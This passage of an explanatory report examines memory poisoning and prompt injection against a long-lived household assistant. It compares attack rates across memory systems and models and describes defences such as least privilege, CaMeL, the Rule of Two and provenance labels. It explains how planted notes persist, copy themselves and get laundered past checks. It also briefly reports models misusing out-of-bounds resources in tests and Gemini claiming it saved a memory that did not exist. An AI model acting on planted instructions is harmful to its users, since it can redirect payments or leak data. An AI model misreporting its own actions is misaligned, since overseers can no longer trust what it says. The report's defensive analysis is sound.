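|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 97.9% | 93.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
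| Graphiti | A network of facts and relations | 100% | 30.6% | 30.4% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta | A core that is always visible, plus searchable archives | 95.7% | 72.2% | 64.1% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 77.4% | 71.7% | 29.3% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Memora | Facts linked to the original sessions | 98.9% | 92.8% | 32.1% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

Graphiti has the highest storage rate in the table and the lowest rate of affected tasks. It stores the whole session, but a search returns only short statements of how things are related, and these often omit the attacker's instruction. In Memora, a search that finds a harmless fact may also return the original session it came from, including the poisoned text.

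### Effect on behaviour

The Mem0 row shows how the stages combine. The assistant retrieved poisoned content in 71.65% of later tasks, and it did what the attacker wanted in 29.33% of those. So the share of later tasks affected is

0.7165 × 0.2933 = 0.210, or 21%.

The calculation leaves out the storage rate of 77.42% because the retrieval rate already covers all the later tasks in every run, including runs in which Mem0 stored nothing. Multiplying by the storage rate as well would count those failures twice and give 16%.

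The 21% was spread unevenly. The attack affected at least one later task in 37 of the 93 runs. In the session that contained the poisoned text, the assistant carried out the attacker's aim in only 9.7% of runs, so a security test that ended with that session would have missed most of the damage.

Pulipaka and colleagues calculated end-to-end rates for five models. The rates combine storage, retrieval and use, but not concealment. The figures below are for later requests on a subject related to the false memory, with a separate model choosing what to retrieve.

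| Model | Stored | Retrieved | Acted on | End to end: preferences and personal details | End to end: how to do tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.0% | 95.7% | 45.6% | 41.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 95.0% | 61.1% | 58.0% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.0% | 87.5% | 82.5% | 52.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 96.7% | 83.1% | 73.9% | 60.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 99.0% | 94.9% | 73.4% | 69.0% | 66.0% |

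The three middle columns are for preferences and personal details. For unrelated requests, the end-to-end rates were 5% or lower throughout.

Sonnet stored fewer false preferences than GPT-5.4, but the full attack succeeded against it more often because it was much more likely to act on those it stored. Its figure in the last column is only 3% because it saved just three of 100 false task memories, and it acted on all three.

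To compare models fairly at the last stage, the researchers also put false task memories in the store themselves, so that a model that rarely saved them faced as many as the others. On related requests, the models acted on 60% (Sonnet 4.6) to 89% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the task memories in their context. The paper's introduction calls this range a retrieval rate, but its results table lists retrieval at 94–98%. Sonnet's caution about saving therefore helps much less against someone who gets a note into memory by another route, such as a thief with the couple's password.

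The kind of memory also affects how likely it is to be stored and acted on. Memories meant to make the assistant leak data were among the hardest to store, but once stored, they were the kind that every model acted on most often, in 44–67% of tests. The researchers think that models find these actions hard to tell apart from ordinary work with files and messages. Invented personal details also had a strong effect, because models tended to treat them as real constraints. If the couple's assistant had a false memory that one of them had a heart condition, it could steer them to expensive travel cover while appearing considerate.

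### Copies, and a memory that fills up

An attack can continue through later memory entries as well as the original one. Yang and colleagues distinguish persistence, where the assistant retrieves an entry saved during the session in which the attack arrived, from propagation, where it retrieves a poisoned entry created or rewritten in a later session. For example, after renewing with the favoured insurer, the assistant might save a note that it used the couple's preferred company. An origin label on that note might list the assistant's own work as the source and omit the newsletter.

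In the Mem0 runs with adapted attacks, 54% of the retrievals of poisoned content involved only the original entries, 4% only later copies and 42% both. In nearly half the cases, deleting the original at that point would have left poisoned material among the retrieved entries. With A-MEM, which links notes and revises old ones as new ones arrive, 63% of such retrievals included copies. Attacks that had more effect on behaviour also tended to leave more copies. The researchers suggest that the model may treat several entries with the same message as an established habit.

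The attack weakens as the assistant accumulates other memories. In 31 of the sequences, the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation, then ran tasks from all four kinds of work. Mixing the tasks had already weakened the attack, so the fair baseline is the same mixed tasks starting from an empty memory. Against that baseline, Mem0's retrieval of the poisoned text fell from 38.0% of later tasks to 19.4%. The share of tasks affected fell from 6.4% to 2.6% with Mem0 and from 14.3% to zero with Letta. Letta had been one of the worst systems with an empty memory because of its always-visible core, but when the memory was full, the poisoned text seems to have seldom been stored in that core.

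Storage rates hardly changed, so the false entries were still being stored, but other entries were retrieved ahead of them. A low rate per task can still be serious. In Memora, the attack affected only 5.3% of later tasks, but at least one task in 45% of the runs. If that task is the couple's choice of mortgage, the harm can be serious even if the other nineteen tasks are unaffected.

The couple's assistant has several thousand notes, which should make a planted one even less likely to be retrieved. We can only guess how much less likely, because none of these studies tested a memory that large. The harmless conversations in *MemoryDojo* were also about unrelated matters, while the couple's own notes on insurance would compete more directly with a false one. But an insurer's agency only needs its note to be retrieved when the couple ask about insurance, which is when retrieval is most likely.

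### From laboratory rates to a product on sale

The 87.5% success rate in the MemGhost tests applies only to assistants that have read an email a capable attacker built to plant a false memory. The chance that a given person's assistant holds a false memory also depends on how many people receive such emails, which none of these studies measured. Most planted prompts on the public web are far cruder and rarely work.

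The choice of cases also pushes some of the rates up. Zhang and colleagues began with 200 candidate cases, put each false memory directly into OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and kept only the 108 that changed its behaviour. It made sense not to spend tests on harmless memories, but the rates therefore don't apply to every false memory an attacker might try. The tests also start with the email already in the inbox, so they don't account for spam filters.

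Pulipaka and colleagues also planted false memories in real products, trying 25 attacks on each of four live websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases, Kimi in 22 and Gemini in 16. The researchers had picked attacks that had already worked on the same model in the laboratory, so the results show that the laboratory setup was a fair imitation of the websites, not that 96% of attacks on ChatGPT would succeed. In several of the Gemini runs, the model reported that it had saved a memory but none appeared, so checking the stored list is more reliable than trusting what the assistant says about it.

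The figures may be too low in other ways. Most of the tests allow only one message, while a real sender can try every week. If each message had an independent 3% chance of success, a sender would have a 46% chance of at least one success in 20 messages (1 − 0.97²⁰). The real chance is probably lower, since a model that refuses one version will often refuse the next for the same reason. Even so, a defender should not treat 3% as safe when repeated attempts take so little effort.

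None of these studies followed an assistant through months of real use. Zhang and colleagues did not model how memories fade or merge over weeks, and Pulipaka and colleagues did not test how well users can find and correct false entries. For someone choosing a product, the rates are most useful for comparison. A buyer can reasonably rank two assistants if both faced the same attack in their normal setups, with background runs included and each stage reported separately. An overall figure alone, or only the share of malicious emails a provider's filter catches, does not show what the assistant does with the emails that get through.

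## Limiting what outside content can make the assistant do

A stranger's email can plant a memory or set off a payment because the model reads it the same way it reads the couple's own requests. Databases once had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which a visitor could type a database command into a website form and the database would run it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database never runs the text as a command.

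Language models have no strict separation between instructions and data. A developer can put markers around an email and train the model to treat the marked text as data. But the markers are just more tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same stream, and training only makes the model likely to treat the marked text that way. David C describes such a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that can be tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it.

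Training and screening make an injected instruction less likely to work. Defenders can also limit the damage when one does work, but firm limits have to come from ordinary software outside the model, such as a bank's system that refuses payments to unknown accounts.

### Training the model and screening its input

Developers now train models against automated attackers. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes OpenAI's attacker, GPT-Red, which sends an attack, sees how the other model responds and tries again. GPT-Red earns a reward when the attack works, and the defending models earn one when they resist it and still finish their original task. Requiring them to finish the task matters because a model could resist every attack by ignoring all requests in emails, but then it could not handle an invoice, which is itself a request for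 money.

GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1, an older model, in 84% of scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. It also attacked a real AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, getting an item's price cut to $0.50 and another customer's order cancelled. OpenAI has trained each release since GPT-5.3 on GPT-Red's attacks. One technique worked against GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time but works against GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. OpenAI found no loss of ability on ordinary tasks. Google DeepMind (2025) trained Gemini similarly, using realistic scenarios and automatically generated attacks designed to extract sensitive information.

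Screening uses a separate model, called a classifier, to check outside text for hidden instructions. Google combines classifiers with several other defenses, including one that removes suspicious web addresses from the assistant's output. This blocks a common way of stealing data, since an address can carry private information to whoever runs the site.

Safeguards around the model can matter more than the choice of model. Anthropic tested its browser assistant against an attacker that adapted its approach and had 100 attempts in each test environment. With no added safeguards, 13.8% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8.0% against Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's first safeguards reduced the rate for Opus only to 7.6%. Improved safeguards reduced the rates to 1.9% for Sonnet and 1.4% for Opus.

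A filter that blocks known phrases is much weaker, because an attacker can reword an instruction to avoid them. Even a good classifier may pass a forged invoice, because the invoice doesn't have to contain a hidden command.

### When the attacker knows the defence

Many published defences did well in their authors' tests because the attacks were fixed in advance. Google DeepMind tried several on Gemini and found that they worked against basic attacks but did worse against attacks that adapted to them, according to SecurityBrief US. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. In the originally published results, attacks on most of those defences had success rates close to zero.

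NIST's AI Safety Institute got a similar result in January 2025 with an assistant built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the best attack the testers developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. The institute advised evaluators to keep updating their attacks and to measure results over repeated attempts.

Given these results, a buyer should give little weight to a low attack success rate unless the testers let the attacker adapt. The defences are still useful, because most hostile text on the public web is crude.

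### Current rates, and the number of attempts behind them

Several recent system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, give results on attacks collected by the security company Gray Swan. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses 1,810 of these attacks, covering coding, tool use and computer use. The Claude figures for the same benchmark come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The last three rows come from a different test, reported by VentureBeat, in which the model operated a computer through its screen.

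| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attacker succeeded at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | 15 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | 15 | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
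| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |

The table shows a clear trend within each company, but it doesn't reliably show which company is ahead, because OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards switched on and the two companies may not have used the same selection of attacks.

Failure rates depend on the type of test as much as on the model. OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra against its own automated attacks. Astra failed about 0.01% of the time when a user tried to override the developer's instructions, and 0.21% of the time when the attack was hidden in outside content. Both figures are averages per query, whereas the 8.5% is for an attacker allowed 15 attempts. The 0.01% doesn't apply to the couple, because their attackers write emails and web pages.

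Whether an attack succeeds depends partly on the setting. In a restricted coding environment, the attack that VentureBeat describes failed against Claude Opus 4.6 in all 200 attempts, even without added safeguards. In 129 browser scenarios, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 when it had two added safeguards, one that scans incoming text and one that blocks dangerous actions before they happen. Without them, the attack success rate was 3.7%, higher than the 0.93% for Sonnet 5, another model in the same family. Even if the 129 scenarios are a fair sample of the attacks a user might face, zero successes is statistically compatible with about 2% of such scenarios being vulnerable.

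VentureBeat found in June 2026 that Google's model card for Gemini 3 listed prompt injection under mitigations but gave no rate. Meta's card gave none either. A buyer comparing assistants from the four companies would therefore have had figures for only two.

OpenAI and Anthropic both released newer models in November 2026, but a newer model isn't always more robust. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's testing of GPT-6.2 showed regressions in resistance to jailbreaks, a related attack in which users try to get around a model's safety rules. A household whose provider updates the model automatically can't assume that last year's rate still applies.

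### A low rate over several years

Suppose each hostile message has a 0.1% chance of hijacking the couple's assistant, and they receive one a day. They will have received 1,000 after about two years and nine months. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

To keep that chance down to 1%, the rate per message would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

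The couple's risk could be well below 63%, because real attempts aren't independent. If each attempt against Opus 4.6 had a separate 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded at least once within ten attempts in 86% of cases. The measured figure was 78.6% after 200 attempts. Attacks probably succeed quickly in some situations and keep failing in others, however often the attacker tries. The risk also depends on the attacker's skill, because 20 good messages are more dangerous than 1,000 clumsy ones.

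For the provider, a 0.1% success rate still means about 1,000 hijacked assistants on average if an attacker sends one message to each of a million households, whether or not the attempts are independent.

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that OpenAI considers it difficult to give firm guarantees against prompt injection. In one of OpenAI's tests, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a single hostile email in the inbox led the assistant to send the user's boss a resignation letter. After a security update, the assistant noticed the email's instruction and asked the user what to do.

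### Official advice: assume that some attacks will succeed

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tells developers to be wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection. Its most important advice is for assistants that have tools and can be influenced by outside text. Developers should design them as though an attacker had direct access to those tools, and use safeguards that don't depend on a language model to limit the worst the attacker could do. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

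The NCSC also recommends keeping detailed logs that include failed attempts to use a tool. Attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so a run of failures may be an early warning. In a consumer product, the provider is better placed than the couple to notice this.

NIST's 2025 guide to attacks on AI systems suggests that designers assume prompt injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted material. They can then divide the work between models with different permissions, or let a model reach such material only through a narrow, well-defined interface.

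### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a program only the access it needs for its task. When the couple connected their bank, they may have granted a general right to make payments. The assistant's regular work needs much less, perhaps the right to pay six saved companies up to $300 each. If the bank's software enforced that limit, it would block payment of the forged $1,200 roofing invoice, however persuasive the email was.

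OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential gives access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised there. Anthropic's documentation, as described in Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), similarly warns that permission to contact a website covers the whole site, not just the operation the user had in mind. An assistant with permission to contact a bank's site to check a balance may be able to do anything else the site allows.

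The same documentation says that a model's behaviour is not a security control. Anthropic tested models' behaviour without an outside attacker by placing tempting resources just outside the permitted area of deliberately weakened test environments. Claude Mythos 5 misused them in 25.8% of scenarios, and the newest models did so in 0.6% to 1.6%. Despite this improvement, blocking the assistant's access to a file is safer than relying on the assistant not to misuse it.

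David C reports a stricter rule from a discussion between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading the insurer's email could then do only what the insurer could do, so it could not pay from the joint account. Applied strictly, the rule would also stop the assistant from paying a genuine invoice it had just read. The next design is meant to keep that ability.

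### CaMeL and the emailed invoice

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich presented CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In CaMeL, one model plans, another reads untrusted text, and ordinary software controls what passes between them. Suppose the couple ask their assistant to pay the invoice that Hillside Roofing emailed this morning.

1. The planning model sees the couple's request and a list of available tools, but not the email. It writes a short program, roughly like this:

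```
email   = find_email(sender="Hillside Roofing", date=today)
invoice = extract(email, fields=[amount, account])
pay(account=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line and fetches the email. It attaches a label recording where the email came from and who may see its contents.
3. For the second line, a separate reading model extracts the amount and the account number. This model has no tools. If the email also contains an order to forward the family's tax records, the reading model may be fooled, but it has no means of sending anything, and the email cannot add a line to the program.
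4. The interpreter labels the amount and the account number as coming from the email. Anything calculated from them gets the same label.
5. Before it runs the third line, the interpreter checks the payment against a written policy. The policy might allow automatic payment only to an account the couple have saved. If the number in the email matches Hillside's saved account, the payment goes through. If not, the interpreter stops and asks the couple.

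The last two steps are needed because separating the models does not ensure that the email is true. An attacker who poses as Hillside and changes only the account number does not alter the program the planning model wrote, so without a policy the assistant would pay the attacker. The protection therefore depends on the quality of the policy, which someone has to write and keep up to date. If Hillside is new to the couple, they still have to confirm the account themselves, preferably by calling a number that did not come from the email.

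CaMeL loses relatively little usefulness on tasks that can be planned in advance. On AgentDojo, a standard set of office, banking, travel and chat tasks, it completed 77% with its security guarantees in force, while an undefended assistant completed 84%. It typically used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes each task slower and more expensive.

The design is more limiting when the plan depends on what the email contains. If the couple ask the assistant to deal with whatever the school wants this week, the planning model can't write the program without knowing what the school wants. Giving it the school's email would again expose it to any instructions hidden there. People buy long-lived assistants partly so that they can make vague requests like this one, so the 77% figure may overstate how well CaMeL would work in the home.

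### The Rule of Two

A simpler test for a whole assistant comes from Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Within one session, an assistant working without supervision should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An attacker who wants to steal the couple's passport scans needs a way to get instructions to the assistant, access to the scans and a way to send them out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. If a task needs all three, Meta says a person should supervise it or some other reliable check should be in place.

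The couple's assistant has all three whenever it reads an invoice and pays it. Each way of complying with the rule has a different drawback for them.

| What the assistant gives up | Effect on the household |
|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It opens mail only from approved senders, so it misses a new roofer's first invoice. A hacker using an approved sender's account still gets through. |
| Private data and sensitive systems | It can look up insurance prices but not the couple's policy or past claims, so its comparisons are rough. |
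| Free action | It prepares payments and replies, and the couple approve them. |

This household loses least by giving up the assistant's freedom to act, since the couple can still hand over most of the work. Meta also allows an assistant to change its configuration partway through a session. For example, the assistant could collect quotes from the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens the couple's policy.

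The phrase "within one session" is harder to apply to a long-lived assistant, because a session that opens no email may still load a memory created from an earlier email. That memory brings untrusted input back in unless it has an origin label.

Neither the Rule of Two nor CaMeL does much to prevent slanted advice. Meta says its rule does not cover less severe results of an injection, such as misinformation in the assistant's answer. CaMeL can stop a hostile brochure from triggering a payment, but if the couple ask for a summary of the brochure, the reading model may still repeat its false claims. If the couple then buy the policy themselves, the assistant has taken no forbidden action.

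### Confirmation that people will actually read

Most of these designs ultimately rely on the user to approve some actions. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra a written policy on when to stop for approval, for example before a purchase. OpenAI tested the policy in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 7.4% of tests, down from 38.0%, and Astra did so in 4.3%, down from 6.8%. The policy did not reduce Astra's rate of data leaks, which was 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it.

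The remaining failures are unsurprising, because the policy is itself text that the model has to interpret and apply. For large payments, the couple should want approval requests that come from the bank or the payment software, because those don't depend on the model to trigger them.

People also stop reading approval requests when they come too often. Anthropic acknowledges that constant requests tire people and make them pay less attention to what they approve, and Meta lists a user blindly confirming a warning among the ways its rule can fail. If the couple's assistant asks for approval 20 times a day, they will get 7,300 requests a year. If one of those is a forged payment, they may approve it out of habit after thousands of harmless requests.

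If each hostile message has a 0.1% chance of causing a loss and the couple approve every request without reading it, the chance of at least one loss over 1,000 messages remains 63%, and the confirmation step only adds delay. If they catch nine out of ten bad requests, the chance falls to about 10%, again assuming independence.

Anthropic's remedy is to ask for approval less often. Its coding assistant can work within a fixed set of permitted files and network connections without asking the user to approve each step. Similarly, the couple's assistant could pay saved companies their usual amounts and ask only about new payees, changed account numbers and unusually large sums. That might mean 30 requests a year, few enough for the couple to read each one.

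If a hijacked assistant writes the explanation in an approval request, that explanation may be part of the attack. The payment software should therefore take the payee, account number and amount from the payment itself, and add anything that ought to make the couple pause, such as "You have never paid this account before". It is better for the couple to approve the payment in the bank's own app than in the chat window, because the assistant can't press the button in the app.

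Background runs are the hardest case because nobody is there to approve actions. Meta accepts that its rule fits badly where human approval would be disruptive or ineffective, and is looking into automated overseers as an alternative. Until those are reliable, the assistant can read and prepare drafts overnight but queue every payment, outgoing message and settings change. The couple can review the queue once a day, when they have time to look at it properly.

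## Controlling what a stored memory is allowed to authorise

The couple's assistant can queue its overnight payments for approval, but the queue doesn't control what the assistant learns overnight and may act on months later. Defenders can check memories when the assistant writes them, limit which memories stay in the store, or restrict what a memory can lead the assistant to do.

### Screening, review and expiry

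The scanner described earlier caught nearly all poisoned documents in known styles, but attackers can write text to evade it. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built false memories that survive the rewriting most memory systems do before saving. The attack still worked when defenders used paraphrasing or a filter for unnatural wording.

A false memory also doesn't have to look hostile. "Hillside Roofing's account ends in 4471" is an ordinary sentence whether or not it is true. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, had a model score disguised attacks and legitimate memories from 0 to 100 for malice, and tried different cut-offs for blocking. The strictest cut-off that still allowed every legitimate action let 25.9% of attacks succeed. Getting that figure below 5% meant blocking at least two thirds of legitimate actions.

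The assistant could also show the user a weekly list of new notes that came from outside and name a company, an account or an address. This would be more realistic than showing every new note. The couple's assistant has saved several thousand notes in three years, or at least three a day, and the couple would probably stop reading them as quickly as they would stop reading approval requests. A plain list of memories is easy to inspect, but a system that searches fragments of past conversations typically has no screen for this. The assistant can only produce the weekly list if it has recorded where each note came from.

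Expiry dates could remove a planted note before anyone uses it. Waiting for the note to lose its effect is not enough, because *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) found that planted instructions still worked after 100 harmless sessions. In the tests by Yang and colleagues described earlier, attacks faded as the memory filled up, but the Trojan Hippo attacks target particular topics, which helps the assistant find the planted instructions again.

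Neither Louck nor Piet and colleagues tested expiry. Expiry would also delete useful old facts, such as the boiler's age. If the assistant rewrites a note and gives the new version a new date, the copy expires later than the original. A safer rule would give the copy the earliest expiry date among its sources.

### Keeping outside text out of memory

The Trojan Hippo attack starts with one email, which plants an instruction to send the attacker whatever the user later reveals about a sensitive subject, such as tax or health. An automated search refined the email against each combination of memory system and defence. Piet and colleagues then tried four defences:

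- **User's words only.** The assistant stores what the user types and discards its own replies and anything it reads.
- **No saving after email.** Once the assistant has opened the inbox, it stores nothing more in that session.
- **Short memories.** The system cuts each stored item to 80 characters, so that a long instruction breaks up.
- **No sending after exposure.** The assistant can't send anything in a session that has opened the inbox or retrieved a memory saved after an earlier exposure.

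The table gives results for Gemini 3.1 Pro after 100 harmless sessions. "Tasks" is the average success rate across seven kinds of ordinary work, with no attack.

| Defence | Searchable past conversations: attacks | Tasks | Mem0: attacks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | 80% | 94% |
| User's words only | 5% | 89% | 10% | 76% |
| No saving after email | 5% | 71% | 5% | 66% |
| Short memories | 30% | 89% | 20% | 79% |
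| No sending after exposure | 0% | 71% | 0% | 65% |

Each attack figure comes from 20 test cases, so 5% means one successful attack. The zeros in the last row are more certain, because the researchers also proved that this rule stops the theft whatever the model does.

The assistant failed some kinds of task completely, which the averages don't show. With no saving after email, it failed every task that depended on something it had learned while reading the inbox. With no sending after exposure, it could no longer read a message and reply to it. The couple's assistant checks their mail around the clock, so almost every session would count as exposed, and either rule would remove much of what they use it for.

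Storing only the user's words has smaller drawbacks, although the assistant forgets most of its own earlier advice. This defence also has a gap that the Trojan Hippo tests didn't cover. The "Summarize with AI" buttons put a company's text into the user's request, so the assistant would store that text as the user's words.

### Recording what each memory came from

A finer approach follows each memory's sources instead of restricting the whole session. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, give every memory a digital signature from whoever wrote it and a list of its parents, meaning the items the model had in front of it at the time. Each parent p of a new memory c gets a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1 for how much it influenced c. Trust runs from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), so a higher number is less safe:

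trust(c) = the maximum, over all parents p, of [w(p, c) > τ] × trust(p)

The square bracket equals 1 if the weight is above the threshold τ and 0 otherwise, so one external parent with a weight above τ is enough to make the new memory untrusted. The assistant can still use that memory to answer questions, but an ordinary software gate blocks sensitive actions that depend on it.

In a two-session test with GPT-5.3-Codex, a hostile document led the assistant to send an unauthorised email in 5 of 20 runs without a defence and in none with MemLineage. The gate can also repair an action. If a hostile note changes the recipient of a payment and a trusted bill shows the correct one, the gate restores it.

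The weights are the weak point. Suppose a model estimates them and its confidence falls with every rewrite, giving 0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the untrusted label survives four rewrites and disappears at the fifth. The memory then counts as trusted, because that is the default when no parent is above the threshold. A note that the assistant saves without recording any parent also counts as trusted.

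Ouyang and Hou offer stricter settings that close these gaps. One blocks any sensitive action based on a memory without a recorded parent. It would also block the couple's own reminder to pay the gardener $80 on Fridays until they confirmed it again.

### Three ways to lose an untrusted origin

Louck uses the term laundering for any step that hides a memory's untrusted origin while keeping its effect. An assistant can launder a memory through its normal work:

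- **Summarising.** The assistant rewrites a web page in its own words, and the result looks like the assistant's own note.
- **Echoing.** A trusted tool receives the attacker's text and returns it, so the text now seems to come from the tool.
- **False agreement.** The attacker plants the same claim in several places, and the assistant treats the repetition as confirmation.

Content checks fail against all three because the text looks harmless. Derivation records work better against false agreement because they link each planted copy to an outside source, but summarising and echoing can break or replace that link.

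### Labels that stay with the content

Louck's own scheme, published in June 2026, is TMA-NM (Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable). It has four parts, all run by monitoring software outside the model.

When the assistant stores an item, the monitor labels the item's origin based only on the channel it came through, never on its wording. Items from the user or a trusted tool may authorise actions. The assistant's own notes may inform its work. Untrusted outside content may not authorise any action.

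The label then passes to anything made from the item. A summary takes the least trusted label among its sources. A tool's output takes the least trusted label among the inputs to that call, and counts as trusted only if the tool is also on an approved list. The monitor can apply this rule without inspecting what happens inside the tool.

An untrusted value can still lead to a consequential action if two independent trusted sources confirm it, or if the user gives fresh approval. Sources count as independent only if different organisations run them and they don't draw on the same data. The user's approval covers one action, with a fixed recipient and amount, and can be used only once.

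Finally, the monitor records every write and decision in a log where each entry includes a code calculated from the previous entry. If someone alters an old entry, the code in the next one no longer matches. The log lets an investigator see what the monitor allowed and why, but it doesn't block attacks.

### A changed bank account number

Suppose that in March someone posing as Hillside Roofing emails the couple a new account number, ending in 4471. The assistant saves it during a background run, and the monitor labels the note untrusted because it came from an email. In April the assistant combines its notes on tradespeople into one summary, which inherits the label. In June the couple ask the assistant to pay Hillside $1,200 for a repair, and it proposes a payment to 4471. The gate then works through Louck's procedure:

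1. It reads the account number from the proposed payment, since that decides who gets the money.
2. It looks for untrusted memories that support this number and finds the April summary. If it had found none, it would have allowed the payment at once.
3. It counts the independent trusted sources that confirm 4471. The couple's bank has Hillside's old account on file, so it doesn't confirm the new one. A second email from "Hillside's accounts department" is untrusted and doesn't count. The total is zero, and the gate needs two.
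4. It looks for a fresh approval of this payment. The couple asked for Hillside to be paid, but they never approved account 4471.
5. It refuses the payment, and the assistant asks the couple.

They call Hillside on the number printed on an old bill and learn that the account hasn't changed. If it had, they could approve a single payment of $1,200 to 4471. They would have to decide again at the next bill, unless they saved the new account themselves, which would give it a user's label.

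A company might have a supplier register and a bank service that can both confirm an account. A household will rarely have two such sources, so most of these cases will end with a question to the couple. Louck didn't measure how often such questions come up in real use. This couple might get a handful a year, because payments to their saved accounts don't trigger one.

### What the proofs cover

Louck calls a defence malleable if laundering can raise an item's label without the consent of the user or a trusted source. In symbols, a defence D is malleable if there is some item x and some series of laundering steps t for which

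D(t(x)) > D(x),

where D(x) is the label D gives to x, and labels rise from untrusted, through the assistant's own notes, to trusted.

Three theorems cover a small model of an assistant, with three memory slots, at most two sessions and two required confirmations. A program checked every state the model can reach.

- If a gate decides by content, or by a derivation link that rewriting can change, an attacker can get a forbidden action through. The program found a short route: store untrusted text, paraphrase it, act on it.
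- If the monitor doesn't fix the origin when the item is written, a forbidden action is again possible.
- If labels stay bound to their origin and the two-source rule applies, no forbidden action occurs in any of the 3,270 reachable states.

Real assistants have far more than three memories. To extend the third theorem to them, Louck used the program to confirm that no single step leads from a safe state to an unsafe one, then argued by hand that this holds for any number of memories and sessions. The general result still lacks a fully computer-checked proof.

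The third theorem is also not very surprising, because the model's condition for allowing an action is the same security condition that the theorem says always holds. The proof is useful for ruling out loopholes such as paraphrasing, but it can't show that a real product labels its channels correctly.

### The benchmark

Louck compared five approaches on eight models from six companies, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek's chat model. Newer models have replaced most of these. This matters more for the undefended rates than for TMA-NM's results, because TMA-NM's gate applies the same rule to every model. The gate takes about a millionth of a second per decision, compared with about two seconds for a model that judges content.

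| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions allowed, with confirmation | Legitimate actions carried out without confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Scoring the content | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Derivation records | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Single-session controls, as in CaMeL | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
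| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Content scoring stopped the direct attacks but did nothing against laundered ones, which succeeded 68% of the time, as often as with no defence. The figures for single-session controls follow from Louck's test setup. CaMeL protects one session and isn't designed to check stored memories, and Louck's version assumes that the memory is clean.

Louck wrote all the rival versions, and the 47% for derivation records depends on Louck's choice to trust a memory whose source is unclear, as MemLineage does by default. In a further test on three models, refusing such memories cut the success rate of summarised attacks from 78% to zero, but echoed attacks still succeeded 74% of the time. Averaged over the three laundering routes, the success rate fell from about 51% to 25%. The stricter version also blocked every legitimate action whose source was unclear.

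No attack succeeded against TMA-NM in 192 attempts by each route, though the true success rate could still be as high as 2%. TMA-NM also blocked all 1,152 attempts when Louck reproduced four published attacks, including Trojan Hippo, which together succeeded 38% of the time against an undefended assistant. The labels stayed intact even with Mem0, which rewrites what it stores, because the monitor keeps them in its own records.

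Removing the scheme's origin labels let attacks succeed as often as they did with no defence. Attacks still failed without the route through two confirmations, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%.

### When a label is wrong

All of these results depend on the monitor labelling each channel correctly. Louck tested part of that assumption by letting an attacker control some trusted sources and use them to confirm a false value. The attack never succeeded with one compromised source. With two independent sources it succeeded 67% of the time, and requiring a third confirmation reduced that to zero. With two sources that shared an owner or a data supplier, it also succeeded 67% of the time if the monitor only counted them, but never if the monitor checked for the connection.

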